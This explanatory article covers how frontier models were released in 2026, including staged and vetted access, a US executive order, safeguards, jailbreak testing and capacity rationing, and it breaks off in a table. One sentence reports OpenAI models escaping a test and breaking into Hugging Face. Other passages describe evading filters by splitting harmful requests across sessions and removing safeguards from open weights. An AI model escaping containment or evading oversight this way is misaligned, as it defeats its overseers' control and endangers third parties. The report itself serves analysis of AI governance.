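# How frontier language models are released: staged access, launch demand, user data and layered safeguards

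## How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a language model at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is one example. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training so that a computer running them can answer questions, write programs or work through a task with software tools. Few people ever handle this file, and most use the model through a service run by the developer. The service also checks who is asking, limits how much they can ask, filters what goes in and comes out, and stores past conversations. To release a model, a developer either sets the terms of that service or gives the file away.

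### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer pastes the login code of a company's website into a chat window, asks whether it has a security flaw, and requests a short program that proves the flaw is real. This text is the prompt, which can also include files and images. Developers handle prompts differently and publish only part of how they do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one approach. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Developers can amend it later, as OpenAI did with Astra's on three dates in September, once to correct scores from a health test that the company had misconfigured.

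The service first checks whether the user has signed in, what they pay for and whether their past behaviour suggests a risk, and the result can change the answer. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which it switches on for accounts that it rates as higher risk. It also sets tighter limits on several subjects for users it knows or predicts to be under 18. A vetted security team can get more help than the public through a programme named Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is what the programmer wants, without the programme and 92% with it. Such an exploit is dual-use because a defender needs it to learn whether a flaw deserves urgent repair, but an intruder could use the same code in an attack.

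Computing capacity also determines whether a request gets through. Each answer occupies expensive chips for seconds, or for hours on a long task, and no developer has unlimited chips. If the user has used up their allowance, or the machines are full, the request waits or fails. This is rationing, a limit that exists because computing capacity is short, though to the user it can look much the same as a safety limit.

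The service then filters requests and answers with classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that label text as allowed or not, much as a spam filter labels email. An input classifier examines the prompt, and an output classifier examines what the model writes. OpenAI uses both, and sends riskier cybersecurity material on for deeper review. The model, which runs between the two classifiers, has also been trained to refuse certain requests. Astra's service adds a check while the model is writing. Further classifiers track patterns of activity inside the model, and if these suggest that harmful content is coming, the service holds back the text while another check runs. All of these are safeguards, a term that covers any measure meant to prevent or limit misuse, including closing an account.

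People try to get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw out something the model would refuse if asked plainly, such as working malware. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the test design, since OpenAI notes in the system card that it built its fixed set of attacks to beat earlier models. The card's jailbreak tests also leave out the surrounding classifiers, so they measure only one of the service's safeguards.

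Developers look for jailbreaks before launch by red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to test it. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, for example, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and had access to unfinished versions for several months, according to a company account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

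Once the answer reaches the screen, the service writes the prompt and answer to a log. This is the clearest privacy risk, because the company's login code stays on someone else's computers for as long as the developer keeps it. But some misuse also first becomes visible in the log. According to OpenAI, a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. A filter that sees one request at a time will not reliably catch this, but a later search of stored activity might. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not store prompts and answers after serving the request. OpenAI says that its monitoring of Astra respects these agreements, and that as a result it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

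These checks use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during internal research takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work itself uses. Astra's public service has a similar monitor, so safeguards and customers draw on the same chips.

### Routes of access

The best-known route is a consumer app such as ChatGPT, where a subscription usually buys heavier use and earlier access to new models. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations first. OpenAI then planned to open it to the paid ChatGPT plans and to developers using the API, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send prompts and receive answers. API customers pay by the token, a fragment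 of text about the length of a short word. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives the price as $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. A prompt of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 therefore costs seven cents, while an automated job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $30. One user running such jobs can take up as much capacity as hundreds of people chatting.

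An API also puts another business between the developer and the end user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. If a bank builds a customer assistant on Astra, the bank is the deployer, and OpenAI's account check applies to the bank. OpenAI may know nothing about the bank's customers beyond what they type. Cloud companies add another layer when they sell Astra alongside other computing services, as Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock do. The customer's contract with the cloud company then helps determine who holds the logs.

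The same model can have different safeguards depending on how users reach it, so a claim about how well a developer protects a model needs to specify the route. In addition to its misuse filters, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks whether Astra is acting outside a user's instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review what happened and resume, but a conversation it stops in the API may end permanently. One of OpenAI's API interfaces lacks this monitor because it does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On another, some requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones. The monitor can still raise an alert about those requests, but it cannot combine them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

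Some developers, including several of the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Users can keep their prompts on their own machines and supply their own computing capacity, and researchers can study the model directly. But almost every step described above disappears or becomes optional for the user. The developer has no accounts to check or logs to search, and users can remove any classifier. Refusal training remains in the weights, though further training by the user can weaken it. The developer also cannot recall or update a copy on somebody else's computer. If a company discovers a serious jailbreak in a hosted model, it can add a filter or shut the service down the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can release a safer version but cannot make people switch.

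### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Developers use frontier safety frameworks to try to decide how much danger is acceptable before the week of a launch. That week is a poor time to decide, because competitors are releasing models, customers are waiting, and the developer has already spent the money. In the framework, a developer describes levels of capability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it must have in place at each level before going further.

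METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Twelve companies had published such policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described measures to limit misuse of a deployed model, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Eleven covered the security of model weights, which matters because anyone who steals the weights can run or share the model outside the developer's control. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

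OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a clear specimen. It concerns only severe harm, and OpenAI sets that bar high: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability, with two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human intervention |
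| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months |

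A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the upper threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's system card, its experts set Astra to attack a hardened browser without hints, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the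 usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is debatable whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

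It is less clear what the threshold then required. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Whether this complied with the text depends on whether the new controls count as the missing standard, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. A framework of this kind does constrain a company to some extent, though less than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections.

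OpenAI is revising the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rewrite that followed the finding about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it "will evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a way to codify its new training practices at the end of September. It appears not to have published a successor to the 2025 version by early December.

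OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. It sets a far lower threshold for the harm it covers, which includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word.

### Four decisions

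A framework can determine whether a developer may release a model, but it leaves open most of how to release it. The developer still has to choose who gets the model first, how much each user may have while chips are scarce, what to keep of their conversations, and which requests to block. These choices constrain one another. A developer can block fewer requests from users it has vetted. Heavier monitoring takes computing capacity from paying customers, and a promise to store nothing makes it harder to notice an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. The June 2026 launch, suspension and return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 involved all four choices at once.

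## Staged release: who gets a model first

Staged release means giving a model to successively wider groups, or with successively fewer restrictions. A developer can stage a launch by audience, for example by giving the model to fifty companies in April, two hundred in June and the public later or never. It can also stage by capability, releasing a public version with safeguards that block the model's most dangerous uses and a version for vetted customers with some of those safeguards lifted. In 2026 the US government added a third form, where officials help decide which customers may use a new model before the public does. Several of that year's launches combined these forms.

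Developers usually offer the less restricted version through a trusted access programme, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. An organisation applies, and the developer checks who it is and what work it does before relaxing certain safeguards for its account.

More chips would end a waiting list that exists only because of rationing, but not a staged release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes both kinds of restriction. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which more chips would not have changed. It also planned to offer a very fast version, running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, only to selected customers until capacity grew.

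### GPT-2 and the GPT-3 waiting list

Staged release of language models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. It published a version with 124 million weights immediately and larger ones in May and August. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

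By then the delay had become somewhat less effective, because in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI also could not reverse a stage once it had published the weights. It could only decline to go on to the next stage.

In June 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an API, which let it cut off customers who misused the model. Applicants joined a waiting list. The list staged the release, giving OpenAI time to review how people planned to use the model, and rationed access to keep demand within the service's capacity. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, crediting progress on safety.

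### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It was the first model in the company's Mythos class, a tier above Opus, which had been its most capable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

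Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws. Anthropic had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The company argued that other developers, including some less interested in safety, would soon have similar models, and that defenders needed to start first. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

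On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model.

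In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic said that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it launched a Mythos-class model for everyone and described the safeguards as robust enough. The two statements fit together awkwardly, but on 2 June Anthropic had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. The ones it launched were strong but, by its own account, not precise, because it had set them to block broadly, including harmless requests, so that it could release the model sooner.

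The 9 June launch is the clearest example of staging by capability. Anthropic gave the same underlying model two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everybody, and when its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. So did requests that looked like attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Early data showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners, without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but leave the cyber ones in place. A gene therapy laboratory could then get help with viruses but not with breaking into a computer. (On subscription plans, Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 because it was short of capacity.)

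Both models went offline within days, when the US government restricted their use by foreign nationals. Mythos 5 came back for a small group on 26 June, and Fable 5 later returned to the public.

Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos through security products that run the model in the background. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described these products, which give customers only a particular result, such as a suggested repair, and don't let them ask for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Its own scanning tool, Claude Security, began scanning business customers' own code this way on 21 August.

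Security teams that need the model itself can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since 6 October. Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic has kept both the safeguards on Fable, the public version, and the restriction on Mythos through several updates. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos are again the same model under two names, and only vetted security and life sciences organisations can use Mythos.

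### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI at first presented itself as more open than Anthropic. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI was offering security features to thousands of verified developers through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, Neowin reported. But it reserved a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, whom it did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI had rated the model below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. OpenAI said it limited the release because the government had asked it to and because benchmarks could not capture every way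 that people might combine the model with other tools.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (The Information, cited in McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). The preview lasted 13 days, until OpenAI began opening all three GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT users on 9 July (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, 2026).

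OpenAI restricted access to some of the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and that more defenders would then get them through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI began releasing the general version, with stronger safeguards, on 3 September. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate defensive work.

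On 30 September, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google appears not to have released Argon to the public since. When Anthropic compared its newest models with competitors' in November, it used Gemini 4 Carbon rather than Argon.

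| Model | Restricted from | Who could use it at first | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Replaced by newer Mythos models, which only vetted organisations can use |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Everyone for Fable 5, Glasswing partners for Mythos 5 | Same split, now with version 5.2 of each |
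| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | Public since 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September | A small group of testers for the strongest cyber abilities | General version public, advanced cyber work through Daybreak Blue |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | A restricted group | Apparently still closed to the public |

Only GPT-5.6 Sol went from a closed preview to a general release of the same product. In most of the other cases, the public got a model with some abilities blocked, and only vetted users kept access to the full version. So far there is no sign of a final stage in which everyone gets the strongest cyber abilities.

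### The executive order of 2 June

The government's role in these launches grew out of existing testing arrangements. CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, announced new agreements with developers on 5 May. NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, explained that developers frequently give evaluators models with reduced safeguards or none, so that the tests measure what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block.

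President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
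3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get the model early.

The order places the 30-day period before release to partners, though news reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage that follows. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a 13-day preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, would release its model to the public after 43 days. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can decline to take part. The order expressly rules out using this review to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

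The length was negotiated. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. A month's delay is expensive for a developer when a rival can launch in the meantime, but two weeks gives the government little time to test a model that may need days of continuous work to produce a single attack.

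GPT-5.6 went through its preview before this framework existed. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Officials finalised the framework that month. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

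### What a small group can find

The argument for staged release is that a developer cannot foresee every fault in a model, but a few early users can report problems while they are still small. OpenAI wanted the GPT-5.6 preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could get their normal work done. Twenty companies using the model every day can answer much of the second question, because they will notice within hours if a safeguard keeps interrupting ordinary programming.

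Early testers are much less likely to find rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every million conversations. It has about a 1% chance of appearing in a preview that produces 10,000 conversations, but it will appear about 100 times in a public service that handles 100 million. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between a preview and a public launch can easily be that wide.

Vetted users are also poorly suited to finding some faults, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. They have little reason to spend a week trying to trick the model into writing malware, and a company that risks losing its access has good reason not to. Glasswing partners use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the developer learns little from them about how well Fable's classifiers resist attack or how often they block harmless requests.

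Developers can partly make up for this. OpenAI had outside experts keep attacking GPT-5.6 during the preview. In April, Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos. That exposes the safeguards to a large and partly hostile public while a failure would do less damage. It's probably a better test than a small preview of the stronger model, though it can't show what people will try once the stronger model is available to jailbreak. A preview without incident is therefore decent evidence that a model has no common faults, but poor evidence that nobody will find a jailbreak.

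### How long the head start lasts

Staged release is also supposed to give defenders time. If a model can find flaws in a browser, the browser's maker needs to use the model before attackers do. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. This is strong evidence that early access produced useful work, though finding a flaw does not by itself make anyone safer.

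In June Anthropic described the bottleneck as checking, reporting and repairing flaws. A person has to confirm that each flaw is real, and the software's maintainer, who may be a volunteer, has to write and test a repair. Mythos can write repairs as well as find flaws, but every organisation that uses the software still has to install them. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that updates its machines once a year can become easier to attack until its next update.

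Other developers catch up while a model is restricted. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI put safeguards on Sol, so its release did not simply give attackers an equivalent of Mythos. But Anthropic could not control what a competitor did with a similar model by restricting its own.

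Open-weight models are a harder problem because their safeguards can be removed. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated a smaller gap across general benchmarks in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

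Epoch's figure is more relevant to this argument because it concerns the dangerous ability itself. Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly available models, so an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier may be further behind the strongest model in a vetted programme. If Epoch's gap held for Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would arrive between early October and early November 2026. That is a rough projection, and benchmark scores may not carry over to real attacks. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

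The benefit of delaying a model's general release depends mostly on whether the people who get it first can use the time to fix something that would otherwise harm everybody else. A head start of about half a year is worth having because it is long enough to repair a browser that updates itself, though it is too short to replace the software in a water treatment plant. Gokaslan and Cohen needed about as long to copy GPT-2. In 2019 the public could do little during the delay to prepare for machine-written spam, whereas in 2026 the organisations with early access could repair specific flaws.

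### Who pays for the wait

Releasing a model to a small group first limits how many people can misuse it. The developer knows who those users are, can require them to protect their accounts, and can investigate if one behaves oddly. This is probably the best-supported argument for staged release, at least for a model whose weights stay with the developer. Some risk remains, since an intruder who breaks into a partner's systems might also gain access to the model, and each new partner adds another possible way in.

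Staged release puts legitimate users without access at a disadvantage. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In June, Glasswing had about 200 members, which is at most around one in a thousand of that number. A security company with access can offer its customers better protection than a competitor without it, however skilled the competitor's staff are. For this reason, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two developers as a new centre of power in the industry.

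Developers also have money at stake in these choices. When OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. There was good evidence that Astra was dangerous, and OpenAI's financial interest doesn't show that the limits were a sales tactic. But the company that judges a capability too risky for the public also sells it to approved customers, and outsiders have little means of checking how much a limit is motivated by caution and how much by marketing.

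Access can also depend on nationality. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations, although Glasswing had by then recruited members in more than 15 countries. A flaw in a widely used program is equally dangerous to hospitals inside and outside the US.

People can benefit from a model they never use, which is a reasonable answer to part of this objection. If the Linux Foundation uses Mythos to repair the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the update is safer. That is a good reason to choose early users by how many other people depend on their software, as Anthropic did. This approach does less to protect software that an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else is looking for its flaws.

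Security products that pass on a model's results without giving direct access partly fill that gap. In August Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The executive order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These measures spread the benefits further than a closed list does, but a researcher who needs to ask the model unusual questions still has to apply for direct access and wait for a decision.

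### Who decides when to stop

Finally, a developer can halt a staged release. If early users report something alarming, the developer can fix the model, or decline to release it more widely, before millions of people depend on it. Developers have more control over a hosted model than OpenAI had over GPT-2, whose weights could not be recalled once published. Halting a staged release is also less disruptive than withdrawing a model after a general launch, when customers have already built their work around it.

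Someone must have the power to stop a staged release, and in June 2026 the government turned out to hold part of that power. Staging creates a list of permitted customers, which officials can then be asked to approve. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding access company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The worry is that a government could favour its friends, or punish a company that had criticised it, and cite security as the reason. No evidence has emerged that the government did this with GPT-5.6, but outsiders could not check because neither it nor OpenAI named the 20 or so customers.

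OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it in the same announcement. It did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a process that developers could use repeatedly. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that position, but its point about defenders is serious, because approving customers one by one delays the people whom early access is meant to help.

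The executive order supplies some of the process that Trahan found missing. It names the official who decides whether a model is covered and limits the government's head start to 30 days. But the tests are classified, and a company that officials leave off the list of partners has no claim under the order, which expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. Participation is voluntary, but the government had just used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, so a company might well hesitate to decline an invitation.

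The secrecy of the US review framework makes this worse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said that the US could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Fortune (2026) reported that in August neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public, and that smaller developers feared a framework discussed with a handful of large companies would entrench those companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A review built around trusted partners is a particular problem for these developers, because once they publish a model's weights they have no further stages of release to control.

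Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do well on a published test, and the questions might give attackers ideas. The case for secrecy is weaker for the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and the reasons for a refusal. Publishing those would reveal little about how to attack anything, and would let a rejected company argue that officials had treated it unfairly.

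In October the White House and several leading companies released another voluntary document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a self-imposed industry standard but argued that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

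## Launch demand: sharing out scarce capacity

A developer can release a model to everyone and still lack the chips to serve them. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, traffic on its API doubled in 48 hours. "We're out of GPUs," Altman said in an interview recounted in Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up*, referring to the chips that run most AI models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all struggled to meet demand for a new model, and each chose different customers to go without.

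### Why chips run short

Forecasting how many people will want a new model is hard, and forecasting how much each of them will use it is harder. People in a chat stop to read each answer, which keeps their use low, but an agent (a model that works through a long task with software tools) keeps going. One long job can use more than 700 times as many tokens as a short question and its answer. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can operate a desktop computer much as a person does, and that OpenAI warned it could use up subscribers' allowances faster than GPT-5.6 Sol. A better model can therefore overload a service even if nobody new signs up, because existing customers give it longer jobs.

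Supply changes much more slowly than demand. Companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and OpenAI's grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Osmonbekov reports that the company has also made plans with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for at least 26 gigawatts, to start arriving in the second half of 2026. To make such plans, OpenAI has to guess the demand for models it hasn't built yet. If it guesses too low, it turns customers away, and if it guesses too high, it pays for idle chips that can lose their value within a few years.

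Adding capacity alone hasn't ended the shortages. OpenAI paused sign-ups for a paid plan in November 2023 and did so again in September 2026, when it had many times as much capacity.

### How a nearly full service slows down

Developers have to start limiting use before every chip is busy, and a simple queue explains why. Imagine one machine that takes requests in turn and needs ten seconds for each on average. (The numbers are only an illustration.) If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, queueing theory gives this formula:

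average time in the system = service time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of time the machine is busy, and time in the system is the wait plus the work itself. With a service time of 10 seconds, a request spends 50 seconds in the system at 80% utilisation, 200 seconds at 95% and nearly 17 minutes at 99%. The delays grow because requests come in bursts, and a machine that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear one burst before the next arrives.

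A 19% rise in demand is enough to take the machine from 80% to 95% utilization, and it quadruples the average time. A developer at 95% can get back to 80% by turning away about 16% of requests, so limiting a few very heavy users can make the service faster for everyone else.

Above 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. If traffic doubled on a service that had been running at 60% of capacity, each hour would bring 72 minutes of work. The service would fall another 12 minutes behind every hour until people gave up or the developer turned them away.

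A real service spreads requests over thousands of chips and handles many at once, so its delays at a given load are shorter than in this example, but they still climb steeply as the service nears capacity.

### Who bears each kind of limit

Price is the simplest way to ration capacity. API customers pay for every token, which gives them a reason to limit their use. Anthropic made Fable 5 fully available on the API from the first day and staged access only for subscription plans, where customers pay a flat fee and an extra hour of agent work costs them nothing until they reach a limit. *OpenAI将重新开放200美元套餐，但Tibo被骂惨了*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who used OpenAI's $200 plan to the full could get about $14,000 worth of use a month at API prices. This gap helps explain why developers ration subscriptions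 first, though it doesn't measure what OpenAI loses on such a customer, because API prices are not the same as the company's costs.

Allocating capacity by price favours people with more money, regardless of how useful their work is. Usage credits bring the same problem into subscriptions, since they let customers pay by use for whatever their plan leaves out. This mostly burdens people on cheaper plans, which leave out more.

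Limits on use over time affect heavy users instead. A weekly limit caps total use, while a five-hour limit also stops someone from using up a week's allowance on Monday morning, when everyone else is working too. The shorter limit is hard on people who work in bursts, such as a programmer with a deadline. OpenAI brought back the five-hour limit for its $20 Plus plan in late August 2026, but promised not to do so for the $200 plan.

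Developers can also steer people towards a smaller model by allowing more use of it. In April 2026, OpenAI's $100 plan allowed between 200 and 1,000 messages every five hours with GPT-5.4 in Codex, its programming tool, or between 600 and 3,500 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5x usage limits for Codex*. People with easy tasks lose little by switching and may get more done, but the lower limit still constrains those whose work is too hard for the smaller model.

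Pausing sign-ups protects existing customers but puts the whole burden on newcomers, including those who would have used very little. Opening access one tier at a time makes some people wait. They may accept this if they paid less than those ahead of them, but OpenAI found in September that people accept it much less readily when they paid more.

### Four launches in 2026

| Model | Limit | Began | Ended |
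|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Up to half of the weekly limit on paid plans, as a temporary offer | Around the start of July | 19 July |
| Claude Fable 5 | Usage credits only, on Pro plans and standard team seats | 20 July | Still in force in early December |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning of possible "hiccups", with no specific limit | 14 July | No end date given |
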